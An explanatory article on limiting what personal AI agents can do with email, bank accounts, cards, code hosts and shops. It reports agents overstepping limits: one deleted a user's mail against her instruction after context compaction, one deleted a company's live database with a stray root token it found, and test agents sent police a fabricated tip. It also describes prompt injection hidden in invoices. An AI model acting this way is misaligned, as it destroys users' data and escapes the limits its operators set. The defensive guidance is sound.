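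Yue attributed this to compaction. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. She had tried the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. She said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. She wasn't sure this was the only cause. Windows Central reports that she had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed some.

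An experiment supports her explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools to list, read and delete email, and the same instruction not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted email without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had omitted the rule in 28 of those sessions and kept it in the other two. When the researchers repeated the rule immediately after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 sessions.

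These were scripted sessions with a single model, so they don't show how often OpenClaw users lose mail. The summaries also lost instructions outside email, keeping only 17% of such rules on average across a wider set of tests. Wang and colleagues propose storing the rules separately from the summary, which preserved over 90% of them. Even then, the agent still has permission to delete and some chance of using it wrongly.

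Yue's agent had delegated access to her mail. Her screenshot shows commands from gogcli, which signs in with tokens. Her posts don't list the scopes she granted, but an agent that can move Gmail messages to the trash has at least the `gmail.modify` scope.

Read-only access would have prevented the deletions. The suggestions she had asked for required only read access, and gogcli already had an option to request read-only scopes. With `gmail.readonly`, Google would have rejected every command to trash a message, whether or not the agent's context still included what she had said. She could then have deleted the messages herself, or checked the list and granted `gmail.modify` for an hour.

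The Outlook arrangement that lets an agent draft but not send email would not have helped, because it also lets the agent delete email. With a separate mailbox, the agent could have deleted only copies, as long as her forwarding rule left the originals in place. But a separate mailbox suits a job like paying bills better than reviewing an inbox, because she would have had to forward nearly everything for the review.

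Like her original instruction, her attempts to stop the agent were messages that worked only if the agent acted on them. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message containing only "stop". An operator in a panic may not remember the exact word. Google also lets account holders disconnect an app in their account settings, which should have worked from her phone without relying on the agent.

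Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote the approval rule into its memory file. The file survives compaction, so the rule is less likely to be lost, but it still works only if the model follows it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, asks what hope everyone else has if a specialist struggles with these agents. In this case, someone who knew nothing about compaction could have avoided the loss by giving the agent a narrower permission.

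### Hostile mail and bad letters

A separate mailbox doesn't keep out prompt injection. If a criminal takes over the gas supplier's email account and sends an invoice with hidden instructions, the forwarding rule forwards it to the agent like any other bill. Forwarding by hand is only slightly safer, because the operator can't see instructions written in white text on a white page.

Giving the agent its own mailbox limits what malicious instructions in an email can achieve. Bhargava's example is a message instructing the agent to forward every email to an outside address. The attacker would receive only bills instead of all the operator's correspondence, though the bills still contain the family's home address and account numbers. An allowlist enforced outside the agent would block the message unless the attacker controlled an approved address. The danger arises because a mailbox that can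 reply combines text from strangers with a way to send information out.

The agent can also send people bad messages when no attacker is involved. It might accept the wrong flight on the family's behalf or send the school a curt reply about a sick child. Both messages would go to approved recipients and stay well under any hourly cap. Similar problems occur outside email. Tom's Guide mentions that agents Anthropic was testing submitted a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police.

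How much this matters depends on the correspondence. Goldman describes a consultant, Bret Greenstein, whose agent arranged a dry-cleaning pickup by email from start to finish. She also quotes Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, about a client who wanted to automate all communication with investors. The agent wrote good drafts but couldn't tell when a funder was losing interest, so a person had to decide whether to send the drafts.

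The household could make the same division, with the agent writing to the gas supplier and the airline on its own and leaving drafts for the school. For agents that have to contact people outside a fixed list, Nylas recommends that a human approve the first message to each new domain. Nylas doesn't label outgoing mail, so the recipient may not know that software wrote the message. An address such as "billing-agent" at the family's domain would give the school a hint. The operator remains answerable for what the agent sends.

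## A bank account or card for the agent

The household has $18,000 in its main account and a card with a $10,000 limit, but the agent needs only $184 to pay a gas bill. An operator can apologize for a bad email but may never recover a mistaken transfer. But spending is easier to limit than email, because a bank can enforce a dollar limit without knowing what any payment is for.

### Five ways to give access to money

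None of the arrangements below requires the operator to hand over the main login.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only data | See balances and transactions | The bank's data connection, which has no function for moving money |
| Prepared payment | Fill in a payment and wait | The bank or card issuer, which holds the payment until the operator approves it |
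| Delegate on the main account | View the account, or also pay from it | The bank, through the rights it attaches to the delegate's login |
| Separately funded account | Spend what is in the account | The balance, if the bank refuses overdrafts |
| Virtual card | Buy things up to a set amount, perhaps from one merchant or until a set date | The card issuer, which checks each purchase |

Read-only access usually works through open banking, in which a bank shares a customer's data with an outside company at the customer's request. Intermediaries such as Plaid, MX and Finicity connect banks to budgeting apps (Advisor Perspectives, *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position*, 2025). The household's agent could use such a connection to check that the gas payment went out or to spot a double charge. It couldn't make payments, but it would see every transaction, including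 those at the clinic.

Many apps used to get the same data by signing in with the customer's password, so only their own design kept them from moving money. Banks were already objecting in 2019. "We advise all of our customers not to share their credentials," Imran Haider of Wells Fargo says in Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert*. If an agent has the password and an instruction to "only look," only its compliance with that instruction keeps it from moving money.

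With a prepared payment, the agent enters the payee, amount and date, and the operator releases the money. Companies often split these two steps between two employees. As with the bank's consent page, the operator has to approve the payment somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the operator's phone, and has to read the details first.

Some banks let a customer add a delegate, such as a bookkeeper or a relative who helps an elderly parent. The delegate gets a separate login to view the account or pay from it, and the bank can cancel that login without affecting the customer's. A delegate's payments come out of the main balance, so up to $18,000 is at risk unless the bank lets the customer set a lower limit. Banks built these tools for people and generally want to know who the delegate is. If a household registered a relative and gave the agent that relative's login, the agent would still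 be using a person's password rather than a login of its own.

A separately funded account has the simplest limit, because the bank only has to refuse payments once the money runs out. Money should enter the account only when the operator sends it, for example through a standing order for a fixed sum from the main account. Many US accounts can pull money from a linked account at another bank, so an agent that can start such a transfer can refill its own account. Two accounts under one login have the same weakness, since whoever signs in can move money between them.

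A virtual card is a card number that the issuer ties to an existing account, with no physical card. When the agent buys something, the merchant sends a request through the card network to the issuer, which approves or declines it based on the card's settings, such as its permitted merchants and expiry date. A card that works only at the gas supplier is of little use to a thief. Restricting a card to one merchant gives much less protection if that merchant is a large marketplace that sells almost everything. For a single booking, such as a flight, the operator can let the card expire the day after the purchase.

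### The most the household could lose

Suppose that the agent's account has an opening balance *B* when something goes wrong. The operator's bank adds a refill *R* at regular intervals, and *n* refills arrive before anyone notices. The bank may also let the account go overdrawn by up to *O*. No more can leave the account than was in it, plus what arrived, plus what the bank lent:

```
direct loss ≤ B + nR + O
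```

If the operator opens the account with $400, adds $400 a week and notices a problem after one refill, and the account has no overdraft, the loss is at most 400 + 400 + 0 = $800. An agent with access to the main account and the card could lose 18,000 + 10,000 = $28,000, before any limits the bank applies, such as a daily maximum for transfers. The table shows how the maximum loss changes with the settings.

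| Set-up | Calculation | Largest direct loss |
|---|---|---|
| Main account and card | 18,000 + 10,000 | $28,000 |
| Separate account, noticed after one refill | 400 + 400 | $800 |
| The same, with a $500 overdraft | 400 + 400 + 500 | $1,300 |
| No overdraft, noticed after four refills | 400 + 4 × 400 | $2,000 |
| Automatic $400 top-up whenever the account runs out | 400 + 44 × 400 | $18,000 |

The number of refills depends on how closely someone is watching. An operator who gets an alert for every payment may stop the agent before any refill arrives, while one who goes away for a month without checking could lose $2,000. Pausing the standing order before a holiday would limit the loss to $400.

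Automatic top-up whenever the account empties removes the cap. With a weekly refill, *n* grows by at most one a week. If the bank instead sends another $400 each time the account empties, *n* grows as fast as the agent can spend. In the last row, the first $400 came out of the $18,000, so the main account can supply 44 more refills before it is empty. Any salary paid in during that time would be drawn down too. People often set up automatic top-up so that bills don't bounce, without realising that it lets the agent spend the money in the main account.

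A per-purchase limit alone doesn't cap total spending either. If the agent can spend up to $100 at a time on the main card, 100 purchases still reach the $10,000 credit limit, which takes 50 minutes at one purchase every 30 seconds. The bank's fraud checks might stop this, but the operator can't count on them. A per-purchase limit is useful in a capped account, where it prevents a single misplaced decimal point from spending the whole balance.

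The same formula applies to a card with a monthly limit, where each reset counts as a refill. If the limit is $800 and resets on the first of the month, a thief can spend $800 on 31 October and another $800 the next morning.

The formula covers only money that leaves through this account. It omits late fees on a bill that bounced and any further payment that a hotel booking commits the family to make on arrival. It holds only if the agent has no other route to the main account, such as the bank's password-reset emails. A low cap also makes large purchases harder. A $400 balance won't cover a $1,200 flight, so the operator has to add money by hand or approve that purchase separately.

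### Robinhood's card and trading account

Robinhood, a US brokerage, already offers consumers a version of both the capped card and the funded account. It launched them on 27 May for customers who want to connect their own AI agent (Robinhood, 2026).

The card is a virtual one attached to the customer's existing Robinhood Gold Card. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the customer either approves each purchase in the company's app or sets a monthly limit, which is compulsory if approvals are off. It lists no other settings, so the customer can't restrict the card to one merchant or give it an expiry date. Fortune (2026) reports that the customer can delete the card at any time and ask for a notification when a purchase exceeds a chosen amount. It adds that the payment firms Stripe and Ramp also offer virtual cards for agents.

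The agent can read the card's settings, but only the customer can edit them, in the app. The agent therefore can't lift its own limit unless it can operate the customer's phone. But at checkout, Robinhood gives the agent the actual card number. A copy could remain in the agent's records, and a hostile page could trick the agent into revealing it, so the monthly limit matters even if the agent never overspends.

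The trading account limits the agent's access to money more than its access to information. The agent can place trades only in that account, using funds the customer deposits there. But Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says that the agent can read all the customer's other Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and order history. The agent with the virtual card can see only that card.

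The formula can also be harder to apply to a trading account. Robinhood started with shares only and said that options would follow. It warns in its general disclosures that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment. In an account that allowed those strategies, *O* would no longer be zero, even without an overdraft.

PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports that, with an addition in October, customers will approve each order by default but can let the agent trade on its own. According to Finder, this default applies to Robinhood's own agents, and approvals for outside agents aren't available to every customer yet. In a test agreement, Robinhood advises, "Do not deposit more than you are prepared to lose." That is a sensible way to choose *B* for any agent, though it also shows how much the company leaves to the customer.

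By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these trading accounts, according to The Information. Robinhood has 27.7 million customers, so at most about one in 400 had tried one.

### What Visa and Mastercard add

A merchant that receives an ordinary virtual card number can't tell whether a person, an authorised agent or a thief typed it in. The card networks are trying to supply that information. Visa runs a programme in which banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants. The customer enrols a card, a token replaces its number, and the bank authenticates the customer and authorises each payment. In October 2025, Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps merchants distinguish verified agents from malicious bots. Fintech News Singapore reports that Visa will also publish a directory of verified agents and let agents pay within limits that users set.

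Visa released a framework for payments made by AI agents on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). TinyFish, a vendor whose newsletter covers agents, says the main requirements include defined payment instructions, identity verification, the cardholder's acknowledgement of responsibility, and retention of order confirmations for 120 days. It also lists controls planned through Visa's partnership with OpenAI, including spending limits, permitted merchant categories and required approvals. A household could use a category limit to let the agent's card work for utilities and airlines but not for electronics.

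Mastercard's June 2026 product, Agent Pay for Machines, is for organisations. Mastercard says each agent gets a credential and software enforces the spending limits the organisation sets.

A purchase mandate is a cryptographically signed statement of what the buyer has authorised, which can be used later to show what the buyer asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one framework for these mandates. Mastercard worked with Google on a compatible system called Verifiable Intent, which gives the shopper, merchant and card issuer the same record of the authorisation. According to Rolfe, in *Mastercard to strengthen trust in agentic commerce*, all three parties can use the record to confirm what the shopper authorised and what the agent did.

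PPC Land describes two situations, one with a person involved in the purchase and one in which the agent acts alone. Applied to the household's flight, they might work like this:

- **With the operator present.** The agent finds seats for $1,140, and the operator signs that exact booking. If the price or the date changes, the signature no longer matches.
- **With the agent alone.** The operator signs a set of conditions in advance, such as four seats to Lisbon for under $1,200 in total, bought by Friday. The agent then chooses the flight and attaches the signed conditions to the payment.

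A computer can check "under $1,200", but people could disagree about what counts as "a sensible departure time". A mandate also stops a bad payment only if the merchant, network or issuer compares the payment with the mandate and refuses a mismatch. If a fraudulent invoice deceives the operator, the operator's signature on the payment is still valid. The mandate may also be hard to use in a dispute, because TinyFish finds no field for a mandate's contents in the networks' public dispute guides.

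### What banks blocked in October 2026

These tools suit shopping better than running a bank account, and in October several large US financial firms blocked agents from running accounts. The firms seem to have been responding to Muse, a Meta assistant that carries out tasks for its users. Muse had more than 10 million downloads after its September launch, according to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*. The table separates public statements from what journalists learned from other sources.

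| Firm | Confirmed by the firm or its executives | Reported by the press | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No outside agents inside customer accounts, and no third-party logins with customers' credentials | | Read-only data through providers such as Plaid, with no transfers or bill payments |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | | Planned connections for balances and research, with no power to move money |
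| Citi | No third-party agents logging in or transacting on its platforms | | Limited read-only data through certain providers |
| Morgan Stanley | Has not observed rogue agents on its platforms | Has begun blocking third-party agents | No arrangement announced in these reports |
| Bank of America | Is working with AI providers so that a human authorises money leaving an account | Restricts agents' access to customer accounts | Read-only balances through authorised connectors |

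Most of the JPMorgan, Schwab and Citi entries come from a summary in the National Law Review, which adds that JPMorgan has given no timeline for letting agents in directly. Schwab's connections will use the Model Context Protocol, which doesn't make access read-only by itself, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out. The limit will therefore depend on the permissions Schwab applies. The Bank of America statement is from its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, speaking to CNBC on 14 October, as reported in IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* goes further and counts the bank among four firms that said outside agents can't move customers' money. Wells Fargo rewrote its terms to put the risk on the customer instead of blocking agents outright.

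Mills (2026) made the most alarming claims on 22 October in *Scoop*, an Axios report based largely on unnamed sources. According to the report, major banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts, usually with the customer's permission and login. Some agents had reportedly contacted call centres or seemed to take actions that nobody had asked for. One executive said it was hard to tell an agent that a customer had authorised from one that had got in by itself.

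Two people then confirmed the restrictions to Reuters, though not the claims about agents acting on their own. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, a banking source also told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials. That is more reassuring than the account in Mills, but outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without figures from the banks. The source also cautioned against calling the activity unauthorised when the account holder had shared the login.

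The banks were mostly acting on what agents might do. No report established widespread unauthorised transfers or confirmed that a customer had lost money. Schwab was the only firm to give numbers. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the blocked attempts at 10 to 20 a week, according to the National Law Review. "It's not many," he says in Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*, because he thinks few people use agents that way in their financial lives.

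### Security and cheap deposits

The banks have a strong security argument against borrowed logins. A borrowed login hides the agent from the bank and, as the National Law Review explains, defeats multi-factor authentication, which is meant to confirm that the customer is present. Criminals are already running "fake agent" phishing campaigns. Another weakness is that banks built their fraud checks around human behaviour, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

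Banks could also lose money. They pay very little on current accounts and lend the deposits at higher rates, but an agent could move a family's spare cash every night to wherever it earns most. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned of agents shifting money from accounts that pay roughly 0.1% to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. The National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. A household with $18,000 would earn $18 a year at 0.1%, and $594 to $900 at the higher rates.

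JPMorgan is building its own cash sweep, according to PYMNTS, so it evidently sees a use for automatic transfers when the bank controls them. Banks also worry about losing direct contact with customers. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, Daniela Hawkins of the consultancy Capco says people may start opening their AI agent instead of their bank's app.

In at least one earlier case, a bank had both a safety reason and a financial reason to restrict automated access to accounts. In 2019, a startup called Cushion logged in to customers' accounts and disputed bank fees through a chatbot, winning refunds of almost $1 million in just over a year. A large bank threatened to block it and urged it to use a middleman the bank had approved. Cushion's founder told Bloomberg he feared the approved route would leave no way to fight fees. That route may well have been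 safer, and it would also have saved the bank money.

In remarks quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), the investor David Sacks says most of the activity Axios described was customers sharing their logins, which may break a bank's terms but isn't a cyberattack. He wants banks to support agents that customers direct, within limits, and points to American Express, an authorised connection in Muse that users can limit and revoke. He accepts read-only access as an interim step but considers full access with the customer's credentials a different kind of risk.

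Neither Sacks nor the banks want agents to use the main password, so their positions are closer than they sound. The security argument doesn't justify refusing every other kind of payment access indefinitely. A bank could instead issue tokens limited by payee and amount. The National Law Review suggests that banks consider an approved route of this kind, with permissions and limits for each agent. A bank that develops one will have a better claim to be protecting its customers than one that offers only its own cash sweep. Singapore's three local banks don't give outside agents access yet either, but The Business Times reports that the country's regulator is planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol that could let agents make financial transactions securely.

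### The unfinished US rule on account data

Whether US banks have to share data with agents depends partly on Section 1033, the legal provision behind the US open-banking rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued the rule in October 2024 to move the industry away from shared passwords. It required banks to make account data available to customers and their "authorized third parties" through a dedicated interface, free of charge.

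Bank trade groups sued on the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule. The first compliance date for the largest banks, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. In August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations. The National Law Review reported after the October restrictions that no final version had appeared.

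It is still unclear who counts as a customer's authorised representative, which could decide whether an agent's provider can demand a connection. It is also unclear whether banks may charge for one. In a July 2025 memo quoted by Advisor Perspectives, a JPMorgan employee complained that intermediaries were "massively taxing our systems" by collecting data several times a day, even when customers weren't using the app. Agents that check balances all day would add to that load, and a fee could make them expensive to run. The original rule was about data, so reviving it wouldn't require banks to let agents pay bills.

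### What a household can open

An agent isn't a legal person and can't become a bank's customer, so an account for an agent is an account in the operator's name with its own money and its own credential. A US consumer can open such an account today, but there are few options. Robinhood's trading account requires an existing investing account in good standing, and its virtual card requires a Gold Card. Read-only access is easier to find. Google and Anthropic have introduced tools that can analyse a customer's finances but can't spend money, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. The firms that have confirmed blocks on agents don't offer a payment account that an agent can sign in to and run.

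The household can get most of the benefit without one. The operator opens a second current account with $400 in it, tops it up with a weekly standing order from the main account, and asks the bank to decline payments when the balance runs out. The agent gets only the account's card number, while the operator keeps the login and the alerts. To pay the gas bill, the agent enters the card number on the supplier's website, so it never signs in to the bank and the October blocks on logins don't affect it. The operator should still check the card's terms, because some banks treat whatever an agent does with a customer's details as the customer's own act.

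The card won't work for every payment. If the school accepts only bank transfers for a trip, the agent can prepare the details and the operator can send the money from the main account.

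## Accounts on code hosts, shops and other platforms

The agent can handle most of the household's bills with a mailbox and a card that can draw on $400, but some jobs need an account on someone else's website. It might have to change an airline booking, order printer ink or correct a web page. The company that runs each platform decides who may hold an account and whether software may use it.

Much as with email, a separate account on a platform that accepts agents puts the agent's own name on everything it posts and gives the agent fewer permissions than the operator has. If the agent breaks a rule and the platform suspends its account, the operator normally keeps their own account, along with its history and contacts.

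### A machine account on GitHub

This practice is most developed on code hosts such as GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Suppose the operator runs the website of the school's parents' association and wants the agent to keep its events calendar up to date. The website's files are in a repository, a project folder that records every change. The operator's GitHub account also contains eleven private repositories of paid work, which the agent has no reason to open.

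Under terms that took effect on 27 April 2026, GitHub bans accounts that bots register but permits machine accounts, which people set up solely for automated tasks. A person must accept the terms for the machine account and provide an email address. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one. Several people may direct a machine account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". GitHub defines machine accounts the same way in its terms for companies.

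The operator is responsible to GitHub for what the agent does, whether it uses the operator's account or a separate machine account. GitHub could reasonably treat serious abuse by the machine account, such as a spam campaign, as the operator's conduct, so a separate account protects the operator better against the agent's mistakes than against the consequences of such abuse.

The household could set up the account as follows.

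1. The operator creates the machine account and keeps its password. Its recovery address should be one that the agent can't read, or the agent could reset the password and create its own tokens.
2. The operator invites the account to the website's repository and to no other.
3. The operator creates a token for the account and gives it to the agent.
4. The operator protects the main branch, the version of the files that visitors see. GitHub then refuses any change to it that hasn't been through a review.
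5. The agent makes its changes on a separate branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch into the main one. The operator reads the changes and merges them.

If the agent enters the wrong date for the summer fair, the mistake stays on the agent's branch until someone approves the change. The review works better if the operator and the agent have separate accounts, because with a shared login, GitHub's records wouldn't show which of them had approved the change. The review also works only if the agent can't edit the branch rules, so its account shouldn't have administrator rights.

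In the third step, the agent's account needs an older "classic" token, which gives access to every repository the account can reach. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends fine-grained tokens, which the owner can limit to named repositories, particular permissions and an expiry date. But these don't yet work for an account that is only a collaborator on someone else's repository, as the agent's is here.

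| Credential | Private repositories it reaches | Name on the changes | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token on the operator's account | All twelve | The operator's | Set by the operator, or unlimited |
| Fine-grained token on the operator's account | The website only | The operator's | Set by the operator, or unlimited |
| Classic token on the machine account | The website only | The machine account's | Set by the operator, or unlimited |
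| GitHub App token | Those the operator selects | The app's | One hour |

In the third row, the token is broad but the account can open only one private repository, so the exposure there is small. The agent could still use a classic token to contribute to strangers' public projects, which a fine-grained token wouldn't allow. If the association moved the website into a GitHub organisation and made the machine account a member, the agent could use a fine-grained token under its own name. An organisation can also give a machine account read-only access, whereas a personal repository, according to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, always gives collaborators permission to write.

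The last row describes a GitHub App, a registered program that acts on GitHub without being a user. It takes more work to set up, but nobody can sign in to it with a password, and its tokens expire after an hour. The operator has to store the app's private key where the agent can't read it, because the agent could use the key to generate new tokens.

GitHub applies much the same limits to its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub, Copilot usually gets a new branch for each job and can push changes only there. It can't approve or merge its own pull requests, so a human has to do both.

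Even unmerged changes can do damage through workflows, which are programs that GitHub runs automatically to test or publish a project. A workflow may have access to passwords that the agent's token can't reach. GitHub's *Review Copilot output* says that, by default, a change from Copilot doesn't start workflows until a person clicks a button, and that this person should first check whether the agent has altered the workflow files. Administrators can turn this step off, but GitHub's *Configuring agent settings* warns that unreviewed code might then gain write access to the repository or obtain its secrets. An agent that updates a calendar doesn't need permission to edit workflow files.

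### The token that deleted a company's database

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the company's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was running in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, it came across a credential that didn't match. To solve the problem, it deleted a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

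The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent made a single request, which took nine seconds and deleted the live volume and the backups stored with it.

Crane says that he didn't know the token could delete anything, and that every Railway token was "effectively root", with unlimited permissions. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that this token covered the whole account, "the maximum access possible", but says that Railway already offered narrower ones. He also concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which type to choose, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

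The two accounts conflict over whether choosing a better token would have saved the database. Railway's *Public API* lists three types of token that customers can create in its dashboard, none of which is limited to particular operations. A token for managing domains in the live system could therefore probably have deleted the live volume too.

| Token | What it reaches | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
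|---|---|---|
| Account token, which the agent used | Everything in the account | No |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Only if the live database was in another workspace |
| Project token for staging | The staging environment | Yes |
| Project token for the live system | The live environment | Probably not |
| Token for domains only | Domain settings | Yes, but Railway's list doesn't include one |

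Crane was wrong that Railway had no way to limit a token to one environment. PocketOS could have chosen a project token, which would have reduced its exposure. But he was right that a token couldn't be limited to managing domains, the job he had in mind, and only Railway could have added that option.

The agent already had written rules against destructive actions. When Crane asked it to explain the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such an explanation in response to the question. The deletion request is much better evidence of what the agent did.

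Thirty hours later, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and customers were arriving at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway has since recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but there was no such delay when a program sent the request directly. Railway has now added the delay to those requests too. It would have protected PocketOS even with the wrong token, since Crane noticed the loss almost immediately.

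A separate Railway account for the agent might not have helped, because the agent used a stray credential, which NIST warns that agents may do. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use a connection that offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on the customer's computer. This might not have helped either, because an old token elsewhere would still let an agent bypass it, although he says the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

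PocketOS needed to narrow the token and also keep the agent away from the file. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four personal agents, though not coding tools such as Cursor. All four enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text, so the part exposed to hostile input wasn't properly separated from the part that should restrain it. A sandbox or a separate user account on the laptop avoids relying on such limits, as long as it contains no old tokens.

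### Amazon's block on Muse

GitHub and Railway want customers who automate their work, but a shop has less reason to welcome someone else's agent. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant on 20 September, less than two weeks after its launch, and banks later restricted it too. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse. According to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, people who use Muse to shop there now see a warning that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". That wording implies that the customer is bound by the rule, even though Meta built the agent.

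One of Amazon's two main complaints is that Muse doesn't identify itself. Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests to the site, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. The other complaint, about privacy, is that Muse can open customers' account pages and order histories and appears to store their credentials, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

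Meta says that customers' passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. It also says that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and that a second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends online. Hiding the passwords makes it harder for a hostile page to trick Muse into revealing them, but Muse still uses the customer's own login and has all the access that login gives.

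A separate Amazon account for the agent would resolve much of the privacy complaint. The agent would see its own ink orders instead of fifteen years of family purchases, and it could still pay with the household's capped card. But Amazon could refuse an agent it hadn't authorised, whichever account the agent used. The operator would also have to check that Amazon's terms allow a second account.

Amazon also has a commercial interest here, because it sells its own shopping assistants, including Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' sites. Amazon says this tool identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so it is asking Meta to follow a rule it claims to follow itself. It may apply the rule widely, since TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI too.

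Delta and Yelp have also shut out AI agents, according to the National Law Review. If the household's airline did the same, the agent could still read booking confirmations that the operator forwarded to its mailbox, but the operator would have to change any flights personally.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of accessing customers' accounts covertly and ignoring requests to stop. It also alleged that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

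Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising income, because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site. Even if this is true, Amazon's security complaint could also be valid, because a shop can have good reason to worry about software it can't identify.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop using the agent on Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The ruling concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The court held that Perplexity's users, rather than the company,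 "accessed" Amazon, with Comet as their tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had broken this law.

The judges also thought that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

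The ruling lifted the temporary ban but left the lawsuit for the lower court to decide. It also didn't give agents a right to use Amazon. Amazon can still block them by technical means, as it did with Muse ten days later, and it may still be able to sue for breach of its terms. The court's reasoning could also cause problems for customers, because if the customer is the one who accesses the site through an agent, Amazon can argue that the customer is also the one who broke its conditions.

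### Agents that identify themselves

Both disputes are partly about how a website can know that its visitor is an agent. The simplest method is a label, such as the text that Amazon wants in each request. A label is easy to add and helps a shop recognise agents whose developers cooperate, but a dishonest developer can leave it out or copy the label of a trusted agent.

Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal to companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. To be more useful than an unverified label, the signal needs cryptographic proof that it came from the agent's provider, like the verification in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. A shop would also benefit from knowing which customer the agent acts for and what that customer has authorised. This information would not show whether someone had hijacked the agent.

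Identification gives a platform choices it doesn't have when an agent looks like a person. An airline could let a declared agent look up bookings but ask the customer to confirm any change on their phone. A shop could limit how many orders an agent places in an hour, or stop one faulty agent without locking out the customer. But either could also refuse every agent that declares itself. Amazon doesn't promise access to agents that comply with its identification rule, and most of the banks that restrict outside agents have offered them at most read-only data.

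An agent with a borrowed login can avoid both the limits and the refusal until someone detects it. So if platforms block every agent that identifies itself, they reward developers who hide theirs. The remaining agents will be the hardest to limit or trace, which is a poor result for a company whose stated concern is security.

Hiding an agent also puts its operator at risk. Amazon detected Muse even though Muse hadn't identified itself, and if an agent is using its operator's own account, a platform that penalizes the account will penalize the operator.

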